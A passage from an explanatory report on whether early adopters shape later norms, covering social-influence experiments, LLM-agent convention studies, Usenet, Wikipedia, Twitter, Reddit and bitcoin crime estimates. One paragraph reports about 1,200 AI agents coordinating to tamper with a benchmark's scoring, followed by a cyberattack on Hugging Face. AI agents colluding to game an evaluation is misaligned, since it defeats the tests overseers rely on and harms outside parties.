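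Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) later reanalyzed the Music Lab data in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* and concluded that popularity affected which songs people tried, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. An early lead therefore worked mainly by drawing attention to a song. If the same is true of AI tools, early users' favorite applications may become prominent without later users coming to like them any better, and a company could undo much of the effect by redesigning its front page.

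People sometimes correct false signals. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* also describes an experiment by Muchnik and colleagues, who added a false first vote to randomly chosen comments on a website similar to Reddit. A false upvote led to more upvotes, while a false downvote led to more downvotes but even more upvotes, which roughly canceled its effect. The users who cast those upvotes apparently thought the comment had been treated unfairly. So early approval may spread more easily than early disapproval, at least where voting is anonymous and the stakes are low.

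### Who got bitcoin first

Music Lab left the order of arrival to chance, but an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) deliberately changed it. In 2014 a student club offered $100 in bitcoin, a digital currency that few students had used, to each of the university's 4,494 undergraduates, and 3,108 signed up. In *Seeding the S-Curve?*, Catalini and Tucker (2016) treated the first quarter to sign up, 777 students, as natural early adopters. These students were more likely than the others to be skilled programmers or to have released an app. Half of all participants, chosen at random, received their bitcoin two weeks later than the rest, without explanation.

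Everyone therefore became a user for a while, and the researchers measured who quit. The table gives the share of students who exchanged their bitcoin for dollars ("cashed out") within two weeks of receiving it.

| Students | Received bitcoin in the first batch | Received it two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Natural early adopters | 10.8% | 18.3% |
| Everyone else | 9.8% | 9.6% |

The delay made no difference to most students but drove away some of the keenest. The gap of 7.5 percentage points is very unlikely to be due to chance, although it amounts to only about 30 people. It was largest on the first day and had shrunk but not disappeared by the fourth week. After six months, about 60 percent of the delayed early adopters still held their bitcoin, and that share had fallen faster than in the other groups.

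Catalini and Tucker think that early adopters enjoy being first and lost interest when they saw classmates get ahead of them. They ruled out some other explanations. A shortage of money doesn't explain the result, since the effect was at least as strong among students with a credit card or a paid internship, and delayed early adopters didn't cash out at better prices than other students. The effect was large in small dormitories, where students could more easily see that others already had bitcoin, but the researchers found no clear effect off campus. That pattern fits their explanation, but the off-campus estimate is too imprecise to show that students there reacted differently.

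The delay also seems to have affected students who weren't natural early adopters. They gave up bitcoin faster in dorms where an above-median share of the early adopters had to wait. By the end of the study, students in those dorms were 45 percent less active, measured by how many had added funds to their wallets. Because chance determined where the delayed early adopters lived, this is better evidence of influence than an ordinary comparison of dorms. But one campus has only a small number of dorms, so a few unusual ones could produce a sizable gap.

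Making enthusiasts wait for a new AI product may annoy them and slow its spread, including among people who wouldn't have minded waiting. But the experiment measured adoption, not norms or misuse, so its results don't show what students bought with bitcoin, what conduct they approved of or whether different first users would have led later ones to behave better.

### Conventions among AI agents

Researchers can also run such experiments on AI agents, programs in which a language model makes decisions and acts on them. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had populations of agents play a naming game much like the one Centola and colleagues used. Each agent saw the rules and a record of its own recent rounds, but the instructions didn't mention a wider population. The agents still settled on shared names. Some populations favored particular names even though agents tested alone showed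 no preference. Small groups of agents committed to a different name could also overturn an established one.

Barrie and Törnberg objected that the models' training data may have included descriptions of such games, so the agents could have been reproducing a known result. When they showed a model the instructions, it identified the game as a coordination game, described repeating a successful choice as the best move and predicted rapid agreement.

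The researchers argued in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that knowing the game doesn't tell an agent which name to pick, because every name earns the same reward. The models the researchers questioned also assumed they were playing with a single partner, and recommended sticking to the first successful name. If every agent had done this, different pairs would have settled on different names and the population would never have agreed. Agents following a memorized script of stable agreement also wouldn't give way to a minority. In populations of Llama 3.1 70B, agents even switched from one established name to another without a committed minority pushing them.

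These are good answers to the claim that the agents were merely following a script, but they don't show that a convention among agents depends on who started it. Copies of one model can agree simply because they share a bias. Bin Tareaf (2026) tested this in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, using open-weights models in groups of 24. At first, conventions seemed to form without negotiation, but all agents had seen the ten possible names in the same order. When each agent saw the names in its own random order, agreement took one and a half to two and a half times as long in seven of eight models and became unreliable in the eighth. The agents could still negotiate a convention, but the shared order had produced part of their original agreement.

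*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence of a common cause. The researchers simulated between 1,000 and 100,000 agents choosing between two words, using choice probabilities that an earlier study had extracted from four older models, including GPT-4o. They varied the population size and who could interact with whom. In 42 combinations of model and word pair, the agents always reached agreement, and in 40 of those the same word won most runs under every condition. The outcome usually depended on the model's bias, and chance events in the first few rounds seldom mattered. Agents that run on the same model start with nearly the same preferences in every group, which may not be true of human founders.

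Their results also suggest that a minority's position in the network matters as much as its size. On a network where a few agents had many contacts and most had few, the median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention was 16 percent when they were scattered at random, 3 percent when they held the best-connected positions, and 35 percent when they held the worst-connected ones. Early members of human communities often have the most contacts, which would help them protect a convention but also make their defection unusually damaging to it. Earlier experiments without such networks put the tipping point anywhere from 2 to 67 percent, depending on the model, so Centola's figure of 25 percent is a poor guide to AI populations.

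Agents can coordinate on misconduct as well as on harmless conventions like names. Passaro and colleagues report that in July 2026 about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and worked together to tamper with the scoring of a benchmark, which led to a successful cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Because this was an incident and not an experiment, it doesn't show whether a few early cheaters drew in the rest or whether most of the agents would have cheated anyway.

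### Regret about choosing AI

People may keep an established habit partly because departing from it feels risky. Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025), in *Would I regret being different?*, asked 245 people in Britain to imagine being a new employee at a consulting firm who needs help with a market analysis. In some versions, colleagues or a manager usually consulted an AI tool, and in others they usually asked a senior analyst. The employee then followed or ignored their example, and the client always disliked the result. Participants rated the employee's regret from 1 to 5.

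Regret about using AI averaged about 4.3 when others usually asked the analyst and about 3.9 when others usually used AI. Regret about asking the analyst was much lower, and it was almost the same whether others usually did so too (3.2) or used AI (3.3). Whether the example came from colleagues or a manager had no clear effect.

The result suggests one way early adopters could make AI use easier for those who follow. Once a practice is common, someone who adopts it and fails has less reason to feel foolish. However, the participants did not choose between the analyst and the AI tool or face an actual client, and the story always ended badly. Kornowicz and colleagues also described only what others did, deliberately leaving out whether they approved, so the experiment covers only half of what Bicchieri means by a norm.

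### What random assignment adds

Most of these experiments used small groups, choices of little consequence and periods ranging from minutes to a few months. These limits could bias the results in either direction. An arbitrary name is easier to establish than a use that people have reasons to like or dislike, so the experiments may overstate the influence of whoever goes first. But participants in a one-hour study have no software, reputations or friendships that depend on their habits, and those are some of the main reasons early choices might last in a real community.

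The experimenters could see what would have happened otherwise, which an observer of a single forum can't. It is hard to argue that a song's success in one Music Lab world was inevitable when the same song failed in another. Caldwell and Eve could attribute the shape of a late tower to the one that started its chain because other chains had started differently. A historian of deepfakes or chatbots has only one sequence of events and must guess at the alternatives.

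None of these experiments combined all the conditions required for a founder effect on norms. Caldwell and Eve introduced contrasting designs and replaced the builders, but the builders never met or judged one another. The MIT experiment randomized when the enthusiasts received bitcoin, but it didn't give some dorms cautious first users and others reckless ones.

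## What happened to early norms on Usenet, Wikipedia and Twitter

Usenet, Wikipedia and Twitter each began with a small group of enthusiasts and later attracted many users who had no part in setting the early norms. Much of what their members wrote survives, so researchers can track some early habits for years, through far more turnover in membership than any laboratory group has had.

### The September that never ended

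Usenet, which began in 1980, was a worldwide collection of discussion groups called newsgroups. No company owned it. Computers at universities and businesses passed copies of its messages to each other. More or less anyone with an account at one of these institutions could join, unlike The WELL, a 1980s forum that recruited some of its early members. Every September, a new class of North American students got accounts and started posting without knowing the customs.

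Usenet veterans taught newcomers by posting introductory texts every month to a newsgroup for beginners. Brendan Kehoe assembled most of the Usenet chapter of his guide *Zen and the Art of the Internet* from those texts. Adapted versions of rules compiled by two experienced users, Chuq Von Rospach and Gene Spafford, also circulated. One version, preserved as Living Internet's *Internet Netiquette* (1994), begins with a reminder that the person on the other side is a human being. According to the Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang quoted in *The September that never ended*, each year's newcomers "could be assimilated within a few months".

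This kind of teaching depends on slow growth. Suppose newcomers need three months to learn the customs. If membership doubles every year, about 16 percent of members are still learning at any moment. If it doubles every three months, half are still learning, so a newcomer who imitates a random member, as in the copying model, has an even chance of imitating another beginner.

Commercial providers opened Usenet to the public in 1993 and 1994. *Do we misremember Eternal September?* (Driscoll, 2023) shows several errors in the usual story of Eternal September, in which America Online (AOL) subscribers flooded in during September 1993 and ruined the culture for good. AOL didn't open its gateway until February 28, 1994. A month earlier, an artist named Dave Fischer had already joked that September 1993 would go down as "the September that never ended". Nobody in that discussion mentioned AOL,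 but people recalled earlier panics over users from the services CompuServe and FidoNet, whose gateways had been running since the late 1980s.

Some of the AOL subscribers' bad manners had causes that better teaching wouldn't have fixed. Their software made it hard to quote an earlier message properly, and it didn't show new posts right away, so people sent the same one repeatedly. They also paid by the minute while they read, which probably discouraged them from studying a newsgroup before posting.

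Usenet's veterans also made it harder for newcomers to learn their customs. Driscoll writes that by 1993 Usenet was known for being unfriendly to outsiders. Regulars ranked people by their provider, with university addresses at the top and AOL near the bottom, and one student about to graduate asked whether everyone would hate him once he had a commercial address. Many newcomers formed communities on the Web instead, where the veterans could not pass their customs on to them. Driscoll relies on old posts and newspaper letters, which are better evidence of how people felt about the newcomers than of how much manners declined.

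The monthly postings were no longer enough by October 1995, when *Netiquette Guidelines* (Hambridge, 1995) offered organizations a minimum set of rules to adapt for new users.

There is little evidence about which Usenet customs later forums inherited. The Generalist Academy's *Eternal September* (2020) credits Usenet with inventing or popularizing "FAQ", for a list of frequently asked questions, and "sockpuppet", for a false identity that people use to support their own side. Any large forum needs words for these things, so the terms could spread without enforcement. Usenet also had the first commercial spam, although advertisers would surely have discovered free mass mailing without that example. The custom of ranking people by their internet provider was unlikely to last, since it made little sense once most people online paid a company for access.

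### Wikipedia's rule pages

Wikipedia, which anyone can edit, opened in 2001. Its editors also write pages about how to edit, including policies, which everyone should normally follow, guidelines, which allow more exceptions, and essays, which give advice or opinions. In *The Evolution of Wikipedia's Norm Network*, Heaberlin and DeDeo (2016) collected 1,976 such pages from the English edition and the 17,235 links between them. Only 169 of the pages were policies or guidelines. Most of the rest were essays, with some proposals and jokes.

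Most of Wikipedia's rules predate most of its editors. Over half of the policies and guidelines existed by May 2005, when the number of active editors (those making at least five edits a month) was still below 20 percent of its eventual peak. By that peak, in March 2007, editors had written over 80 percent of the policies and guidelines but less than a third of the other pages. Later arrivals mostly added commentary to existing rules.

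Heaberlin and DeDeo measured the importance of each Wikipedia rule page by its centrality, the share of visits it would receive in the long run from a reader moving through the pages at random. This reader usually follows a link from one rule page to another, but 15 percent of the time jumps to any page in the collection. A page is more central when many pages link to it, especially if those pages are themselves central. The 20 most central pages in 2015 were all policies or guidelines, led by the rules to write from a neutral point of view and to include only verifiable information. Editors had created all 20 by the end of 2006, and 11 of them before 2004, when the active population was under 3 percent of its peak.

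The pages' centrality in 2001 correlates at 0.87 with their centrality in 2015, where 1 would mean that their relative standing hadn't changed. That is high for a site that had grown so much, but it covers only pages that existed in 2001, which include just four of the 2015 top 20. The year-to-year correlations, which include later pages as they appear, are all above 0.9.

A head start could explain part of this. Pages with fewer than 100 incoming links gained about 12.7 percent more each year, and at that rate, ten extra years would give a page 3.3 times as many links. Only old pages reached the very top, but most old pages never did. When Heaberlin and DeDeo tried to predict centrality from age, length and editing history together, age made no detectable difference, while the number of people who had edited the page mattered a great deal. Prominent pages also attract editors, so that number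 may be partly a result of centrality.

Wikipedia's early editors wrote many rules, and the community kept some of them central, perhaps because any encyclopedia written by strangers needs rules about neutrality and evidence. In that case, other founders would have ended up with similar ones. Another possible reason is that people who disliked the rules never joined. Heaberlin and DeDeo mention both explanations, and add that editors who disagree with a central rule may find it easier to reinterpret it than to replace it.

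Their data can't rule out reinterpretation. Anyone can rewrite a rule page, and links to it stay the same even if its instructions change. Editors' behavior can also depart from the written rules. One essay describes editors who get around the neutrality rule by being scrupulously polite, and a well-known page tells people to ignore any rule that stops them from improving the encyclopedia. The sample also contains only pages that still existed in August 2015, so if editors had deleted an early rule by then, its failure wouldn't appear in the results.

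The number of active Wikipedia editors began a long decline after 2007, so growth put much less pressure on the rules. The rules may have caused some of that decline. Aaron Halfaker and colleagues (2013), in *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, found that strict quality control was driving away well-meaning newcomers, and that the rules had become harder to change, especially for newer editors. This is evidence against the idea that later editors simply agreed with all the rules they found.

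Comparing Wikipedia's language editions would be a better test. There were 291 at the time, each with considerable freedom to set its own rules. If editions with different founders arrived at the same central rules, that would point to a common cause. However, founders of later editions could also have copied the English rules.

### Who controls the rules

Early members can also keep their influence by holding on to positions of authority. In 1911, the sociologist Robert Michels argued for an "iron law" that democratic organizations fall under the control of a few leaders as they grow. *Laboratories of Oligarchy?* (Aaron Shaw and Benjamin Mako Hill, 2014) tested this law on 683 wikis and found support for it. Heaberlin and DeDeo summarize this research as showing that early users come to monopolize power and get into increasing conflict with everyone else.

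Because this result covers hundreds of communities, it is less likely to be a peculiarity of one site. It suggests that founders tend to keep power, which is one way their preferences could persist after they become a minority. Heaberlin and DeDeo give the example of early editors who are mostly students with flexible hours. These editors might develop rules that reward people who can answer criticism in quick bursts, which would put later editors with jobs at a disadvantage in every dispute. But the result doesn't show that different founders would have written different rules, since any group that arrived first might have kept power and enforced much the same ones.

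### How Twitter users learned to retweet

Twitter opened in 2006 and let users send their followers public messages, or tweets, of up to 140 characters. It had no function for passing on someone else's tweet, so users copied the text and invented ways to credit the author. *The Emergence of Conventions in Online Social Networks* (Kooti, Yang and colleagues, 2012) traced seven of these through 1.7 billion tweets, nearly everything users had posted publicly by September 2009. A companion paper, *Predicting Emerging Social Conventions in Online Social Networks* (Kooti, Mason and colleagues, 2012), examined why people chose one form over another.

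| Form | First use | People who used it at least once | Share who later switched to another form |
|---|---|---|---|
| via | March 2007 | 751,547 | 18% |
| HT ("heard through" or "hat tip") | October 2007 | 8,346 | 31% |
| Retweet | November 2007 | 36,601 | 68% |
| Retweeting | January 2008 | 50,400 | 74% |
| RT | January 2008 | 1,836,852 | 23% |
| R/T | June 2008 | 5,300 | 58% |
| Recycling symbol | September 2008 | 3,305 | 36% |

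RT was the fifth way of marking a repost to appear on Twitter, yet it easily became the most common, so a head start wasn't decisive. Its first user had already tried "via" and "Retweet", and the first tweet to contain RT was exactly 140 characters long, Twitter's limit at the time, so he had probably shortened the word to make the message fit. "Retweet" and "Retweeting" had started earlier and at one time grew as fast as RT or faster, but many of their users switched.

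The length limit explains why the long forms lost, but not why RT beat HT, which was equally short and three months older. RT may have had an advantage because it abbreviated a word that Twitter users had made up for repeating another user's tweet, whereas HT came from blogs, where it credited a source without necessarily repeating the source's words. RT then seems to have attracted more users because it was already popular. By February 2009 it was far ahead, and after that users of "Retweeting", "Retweet" and R/T abandoned them at a sharply higher rate. The date on which people first used a form was a better predictor of their choice than what their own contacts were using, as one would expect if most people follow the majority.

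The earliest users of each form were the site's core members. The first thousand typically had about a hundred times as many followers as ordinary users, and they were much more likely to describe themselves with words such as "developer" and "geek". This was true of both the forms that failed and those that succeeded, although few people were early users of more than one. The kind of person who adopted a form first therefore can't explain which form won, and Twitter offers no evidence on what a different kind of early adopter would have done.

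The recycling symbol was awkward to type and ended up the least used option, even though one of Twitter's founders promoted it as an improvement and another passed the message on.

In November 2009 Twitter introduced a retweet button. Evan Williams, then its chief executive, defended the design in *why retweet works way it does* (2009). He argued that when users retweeted by hand, readers confused the author with the person passing the tweet on, people altered the wording to save space, and spammers faked endorsements from well-known users. The button sent out the original unchanged, under its author's name and picture. It did not let users add a comment, which Williams expected some of them to dislike, but they could still retweet by hand.

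King recalls in *Building the Retweet Button* that staff worried about showing people tweets from accounts they hadn't chosen to follow. Some users complained after the launch but, as he remembers it, soon forgot about it. *The Tweets They are a-Changin’* (Liu, Kliman-Silver and Mislove, 2014) found that use of the button rose quickly and had overtaken replies by late 2013, and The Daily Dot reported that retweets typed by hand were declining. Users had settled on RT over six alternatives without any help from Twitter, but this one software change displaced it within a few years.

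Passing on other people's tweets with credit became more common than ever. Users also invented the hashtag, which marks a topic, and began writing @ before a name to mention someone. Twitter built both into its software without changing how they looked. Between Twitter's early years and 2013, the share of its users who were in the United States and Canada fell from over 80 percent to 32 percent, yet by 2013 over half of all tweets mentioned somebody with an @. The conventions lasted as the users changed, but their survival owed a good deal to the company's decision to adopt them.

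### Members who stop adapting

A community's customs can change even if its veterans keep their habits. In *No Country for Old Members*, Cristian Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues (2013) studied the language of two beer-review websites. New reviewers picked up the site's current vocabulary but eventually stopped adapting, and they came to sound old-fashioned as the group's language kept changing. Koshy, Zhong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modeling Group Socialization in Online Communities* that this doesn't prove newcomers caused the change. It does mean that founders may keep an early custom in their own posts for years without passing it on.

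A site-wide average can hide all of this. In *Averaging Gone Wrong*, Barbosa, Cosley and colleagues (2015) analyzed 1.17 billion Reddit comments from 2007 to 2014, grouping users by the year they joined. In every group, comments got longer over time, after a drop at the start. The site-wide average still fell, which seems to confirm the common complaint that Reddit was getting worse, but it fell because users who joined later wrote shorter comments than earlier users did, and there were more and more of them.

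An invented example shows how a forum's average comment can get shorter even as its veterans write more. A forum has 100 founders whose comments average 200 characters. A year later the founders average 210, but 300 newcomers have joined who average 100, so the average across all members has fallen to about 128. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Similarly, when an early custom becomes less common, an observer could wrongly conclude that veterans abandoned it when newcomers just didn't pick it up.

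Departures can also make it look as though members changed when they didn't. Barbosa and colleagues found that average posting among Reddit users rose with time on the site because less active users quit. Those who stayed for years were about as active at the beginning as they would ever be. Habits could appear to spread through a forum in the same way. If half of the newcomers already write as the founders do, and the other half feel out of place and leave, the remaining members will seem to have learned the founders' style.

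### Sudden growth on Reddit

Reddit is divided into thousands of communities, called subreddits, each with its own volunteer moderators. For years the company showed a selection of them to every visitor by default. A subreddit added to the selection could receive a large number of newcomers almost overnight, so these additions are a fairly good natural experiment on Eternal September.

Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues (2017) examined ten such subreddits in *Better When It Was Smaller?*. Users' ratings of comments dipped briefly and then recovered. Complaints about quality didn't become more frequent, and the language didn't become more like that of the rest of Reddit. Reddit may have picked communities that seemed able to cope, so the result might not hold for an average one. Still, it shows that a crowd of newcomers doesn't necessarily erase a group's habits.

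For *Surviving an "Eternal September"* (2016), Charles Kiene and colleagues interviewed members of NoSleep, a horror-fiction forum that survived this kind of growth. They attributed its survival to well-coordinated moderators, ordinary members who helped enforce the rules, and software that limited the damage from violations. This explanation is plausible, but interviews at a single successful community can't show which of these factors were necessary.

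Koshy and colleagues tried to measure how much newcomers and communities influence each other. They took 112 young, growing subreddits and modeled each user's words as a mixture of the local vocabulary and the vocabulary of other subreddits where that person had posted the month before. This model predicted the words of users whose posts weren't used to fit it slightly better than a model in which everyone adopts the local language completely, and far better than one in which nobody adopts it. They conclude that newcomers and communities both adapt, but that communities usually influence newcomers more than newcomers influence them.

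That pull comes partly from the topic. People in a football forum write about football whether or not they have learned anything from its founders, and the model can't separate this from imitation. When Koshy and colleagues looked closely at nine subreddits, those that scored highest for conformity had narrow topics as well as strict rules. They had also picked the nine to cover a range of expected results, which is a reasonable way to check that a measure makes sense but provides weak evidence about what strict rules do.

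Other research they review fits their conclusion better than its opposite. In a 2019 study by Srinivasan and colleagues, people tended to match the hostility of whichever subreddit they joined, so the same person could be civil in one and nasty in another. A fixed difference in character between early and late users wouldn't produce this pattern.

### Written rules and the people who enforce them

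Usenet's informal manners didn't last, even though veterans wrote them down and posted them every month. Newcomers who ignored them could expect insults, but most newsgroups had no one who could remove bad posts or exclude the people who kept making them. Wikipedia, whose written rules did last, gives its users more power to enforce them. Administrators can block people, and any editor can undo an edit and cite the rule behind the decision.

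The records therefore support a narrower claim, that early rules last longer when people or software can apply them to each new arrival. NoSleep and Twitter both fit this claim. On Twitter, the retweet button credited the original author automatically, so nobody had to teach later users to do it.

Even this claim rests on comparisons between very different places. Usenet grew mainly because providers connected millions of people who had never heard of it, while people came to Wikipedia to work on an encyclopedia, which gave them a reason to put up with its rules. Strict enforcement can also make an early rule look well supported among the remaining members by driving away everyone who dislikes it. Researchers would have to ask the people who left to find out whether this happened.

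## Bitcoin's first users and its later uses

Bitcoin is a digital currency that runs without a bank. Its users' computers keep a shared public record, the blockchain, which lists every payment since January 3, 2009. This gives researchers a record of what the first users did, in addition to anything they wrote in old forum posts. The blockchain doesn't include users' names or what they were paying for, so researchers have to infer both. The MIT experiment randomized who got bitcoin first on one campus, but nobody randomized early access to the currency as a whole.

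### A small and changing group

Bitcoin grew out of the cypherpunk movement, which formed around a mailing list in 1992. Its members hoped to use cryptography to protect people's privacy from governments and companies, and several had proposed forms of electronic money before someone using the name Satoshi Nakamoto published a design for Bitcoin in 2008. Hal Finney, a programmer and longtime cypherpunk, was one of the first to run the software.

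Many of the others were hobbyists who mined bitcoin. Miners use computers to compete to solve a puzzle, and about every ten minutes a winner adds a new batch of payments, called a block, to the record and receives newly created bitcoin. At first, a home computer was powerful enough to win.

In *Cooperation among an anonymous group protected Bitcoin during failures of decentralization*, Blackburn, Huber and colleagues (2022) traced this mining up to February 9, 2011, when one bitcoin was first worth a dollar. By then, 64 miners had produced about 2.7 million bitcoins, a little over half of all that existed, and Nakamoto alone had produced 1.1 million. According to an earlier estimate, the community had grown to about 75,000 people by the same date. Both figures can be right, since most of those people could have owned very little.

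This concentration was dangerous because anyone who controls most of the network's computing power can spend the same coins twice. Besides Nakamoto, 28 miners at times produced most of at least six consecutive blocks, so they could have tried it. Blackburn and colleagues found no sign that anyone did, which they attribute to altruism. In their experiments, people playing a game modeled on the miners' dilemma usually passed up the chance to cheat, even when they couldn't gain by refraining. But the largest miners also had a selfish reason not to cheat, since they owned much of the bitcoin that an attack would have devalued.

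The community's interests changed around the middle of 2010, as thousands of people with small holdings arrived. About 22 percent of forum posts by earlier members were about building and connecting the software, compared with 9 percent of posts by later arrivals. The later arrivals wrote more about buying and selling (24 percent of posts, compared with 14 percent). The first known purchase, two pizzas for 10,000 bitcoins, was in May 2010, sixteen months after the launch.

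Silk Road, an online market best known for illegal drugs, opened in early 2011. Buyers reached it through Tor, software that hides where a computer is, then paid in bitcoin and reviewed the sellers. Satoshi Dice followed in 2012. Badev, an economist at the US Federal Reserve, and a colleague described it as the largest gambling service that took bitcoin.

*The Evolution of the Bitcoin Economy* (Tasca, Liu and Hayes, 2016) sorted many Bitcoin users into types of business by their payment patterns and found three phases in the currency's use. Miners dominated the first, which lasted until March 2012, as Fintech News Switzerland reported. Gambling and black markets were prominent in the second phase and legitimate businesses in the third, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *New Study Reveals Bitcoin Economy Maturing to Mainstream Enterprise*.

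Bitcoin's early use therefore depends heavily on which date counts as early. In 2009 people were mostly testing software, and by 2012 many were gambling or buying drugs. The groups overlapped. Blackburn and colleagues link one early miner to Ross Ulbricht, who created Silk Road, and another to Michael Brown, who demanded $1 million in bitcoin for what he said were the tax returns of Mitt Romney, then a US presidential candidate.

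### From addresses to crimes

Bitcoin payments go from one address to another. An address works like an account number, except that anyone can create as many as they like, so researchers first have to work out which addresses have the same owner. If one payment draws on addresses A and B, and another draws on B and C, they usually assume all three belong to one owner, because spending from an address requires its secret key. This method misses the connection when an owner never uses two addresses together, which inflates the count of users. It can also treat strangers as one owner when they pool their payments to hide who is paying whom, unless researchers filter those payments out.

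To decide which users were criminals, Foley, Karlsen and Putniņš (2019), in *Sex, drugs, and bitcoin*, began with people they could identify fairly directly. They found 1,016 through police seizures of bitcoin and 448 through addresses posted on forums. About six million more had exchanged bitcoin with one of 17 darknet markets, which are sites like Silk Road that people can reach only through software such as Tor. Together, these users made up 6 percent of all bitcoin users but took part in 32 percent of transactions.

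The researchers then looked for the remaining offenders in two ways. The first method started with the known offenders in one group and everybody else in another. It moved any user who traded disproportionately with the opposite group, and repeated this until nobody moved. The second method used signs such as payments to services that disguise where coins came from, and accounted for known offenders not being a random sample of all offenders. The first method classed 29 percent of users as mainly illegal, and the second 23 percent. The similar results are weaker evidence than two independent estimates would be, because both methods relied on the same known offenders and the same grouping of addresses.

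The known offenders' share of activity was highest in 2009, before Silk Road existed and before the first known purchase of anything with bitcoin. This is probably because Foley and colleagues label people instead of payments, so someone who mined in 2009 and bought drugs in 2012 counts as an illegal user throughout. They attach little importance to 2009 because there were so few users that year.

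### Why the estimates differ so much

Foley and colleagues attribute 46 percent of bitcoin transactions over their whole study period to illegal users. Makarov and Schoar (2021), in *Blockchain Analysis of the Bitcoin Market*, found that illegal transactions, scams and gambling together made up less than 3 percent of volume. That is a share of volume rather than of transactions, so it isn't directly comparable with the 46 percent.

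| | Foley and colleagues | Makarov and Schoar |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2009 to April 2017 | From 2015; the 3 percent figure is for the end of 2020 |
| What they counted | All remaining trade by users classed as mainly illegal | Payments to known illegal services, scams and gambling sites |
| Payments to and from exchanges | Removed | Included |
| Result | 46% of transactions, 23% of their dollar value | Under 3% of value |

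Illegal payments were smaller than average, so they made up a larger share of transactions than of the money transferred. The 3 percent figure should therefore be compared with 23 percent.

Much of the remaining gap comes from how the papers treat exchanges, the companies where people trade bitcoin for dollars or other currencies. Foley and colleagues excluded them because they wanted to know what people bought with bitcoin, and changing money isn't a purchase. Makarov and Schoar kept them, and found that exchanges and trading desks accounted for about 80 percent of volume. If illegal services, scams and gambling make up 3 percent of all volume, they make up 15 percent of what remains after removing that 80 percent. This arithmetic is rough, but it suggests that the choice of denominator explains more than half of the gap.

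Makarov and Schoar also argue that the earlier paper overcounted. Someone with 10 bitcoins at one address who wants to pay 1 has to send all 10 and get 9 back as change, often at a new address. Criminals may repeat this many times to hide a trail, and each step can look like another payment between criminals. Makarov and Schoar traced such chains back to their origin and concluded that 90 percent of volume on the blockchain was this kind of shuffling. But their own figure for crime is probably too low, since it covers only services that they or a tracing company identified.

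The two estimates are useful for different questions, and neither is simply wrong. Purchases, a large share of which were illegal, matter for understanding what bitcoin was good for as money in 2013. Makarov and Schoar's answer, speculation, is much more useful for explaining why people held bitcoin in 2020.

### A smaller share of a larger total

Foley and colleagues estimate that illegal users made 60 to 80 percent of transactions for much of the period, and that their numbers began growing rapidly three or four years before those of legal users. Their share fell steadily from the beginning of 2016. Between then and April 2017, the estimated number of illegal users rose from 21 million to 27 million, while the number of legal users rose from 21 million to 77 million. Illegal users therefore went from half of all users to about a quarter, even though their number grew. The method of grouping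 addresses inflates all four user counts. By April 2017, illegal users were trading about $76 billion a year.

Some offenders may also have moved to currencies that are harder to trace. After AlphaBay, a large darknet market, began accepting Monero, one such currency, in August 2016, illegal bitcoin transactions fell by about 90,000 a day relative to legal ones, from 217,000. A drop that large is hard to reconcile with a market operator's estimate, also cited in the paper, that bitcoin still accounted for 98 percent of transactions.

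Most newer estimates come from private companies that trace bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies. Totals from Chainalysis and TRM Labs appear most often. Both companies sell their services to police forces, which want to find crime, and to cryptocurrency businesses, which want crime to look rare, so it isn't clear whether commercial bias would raise or lower their estimates. Transparency International U.S. (2026) advises readers to treat such figures as showing a direction, not as definitive.

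The table gives their estimates of illicit payments in all the cryptocurrencies they cover, in billions of dollars. The Chainalysis figures for 2023 and 2024 come from *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025), except for the revised 2024 total. That total and the one for 2025 come from Torpey's *Illicit Crypto Flows Climbed to $154 Billion in 2025*. The rest come from TRM Labs' *2026 Crypto Crime Report* (2026).

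| Year | Chainalysis, first estimate | Chainalysis, one year later | TRM Labs | Illicit share of volume (TRM Labs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 24.2 | 46.1 | 73.3 | 2.4% |
| 2024 | 40.9 | 57.2 | 64.5 | 1.3% |
| 2025 | 154 | not yet available | 158 | 1.2% |

Chainalysis and TRM Labs both found that illicit payments more than doubled in 2025, but TRM Labs found that their share of total volume fell slightly because total volume grew faster. The share also depends on how each company defines volume. Chainalysis first put the illicit share for 2024 at 0.14 percent, about a ninth of TRM Labs' figure, although its estimate of illicit payments in dollars was only about a third lower.

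First estimates of illicit payments are nearly always too low because investigators keep identifying criminals' addresses for years. An apparent fall in the latest year may therefore disappear when the estimate is revised. Chainalysis initially reported that illicit payments fell from $46.1 billion in 2023 to $40.9 billion in 2024, but its revised figure for 2024 is above $46.1 billion.

Most of the jump in 2025 came from payments to sanctioned people, companies and states. According to Asia Times, these made up $104 billion of the $154 billion in Chainalysis' total. Torpey reports that they rose 694 percent from 2024, which implies a 2024 figure of about $13 billion. All other illicit payments therefore rose only from about $44 billion to $50 billion. TRM Labs traces much of the increase to A7A5, a digital token tied to the Russian ruble, but warns that not every payment in it was an attempt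 to evade sanctions. Governments also added large organizations to their sanctions lists in 2025, and payments to an organization count as illicit once it is listed.

TRM Labs's totals exclude money that offenders made from ordinary crimes and later converted into cryptocurrency, the laundering of illicit funds, and all addresses it hasn't tied to a crime. Chainalysis's totals mostly leave out conventional drug trafficking, which looks the same as legal trade on a blockchain, and its 2025 report didn't cover Monero.

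Estimates for all of 2026 aren't available yet, but Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) reports that one theft from the exchange Binance came to $6.4 billion, the largest in the history of cryptocurrency. That is nearly double the $3.4 billion that thieves took in all of 2025, according to Fortune (2025), which also used Chainalysis data.

Bitcoin's share of illicit cryptocurrency volume fell from roughly 70 percent in 2020 to 7 percent in 2025, according to Chainalysis data reported by BeInCrypto, while the share of stablecoins, which hold a fixed value against an ordinary currency, rose to 84 percent. But total illicit volume grew from only about $11 billion in 2020, so the dollar value of illicit bitcoin payments still rose, from about $8 billion to $11 billion. Because one bitcoin cost several times more in 2025, criminals moved fewer bitcoins that year than in 2020.

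### The founders' ideals

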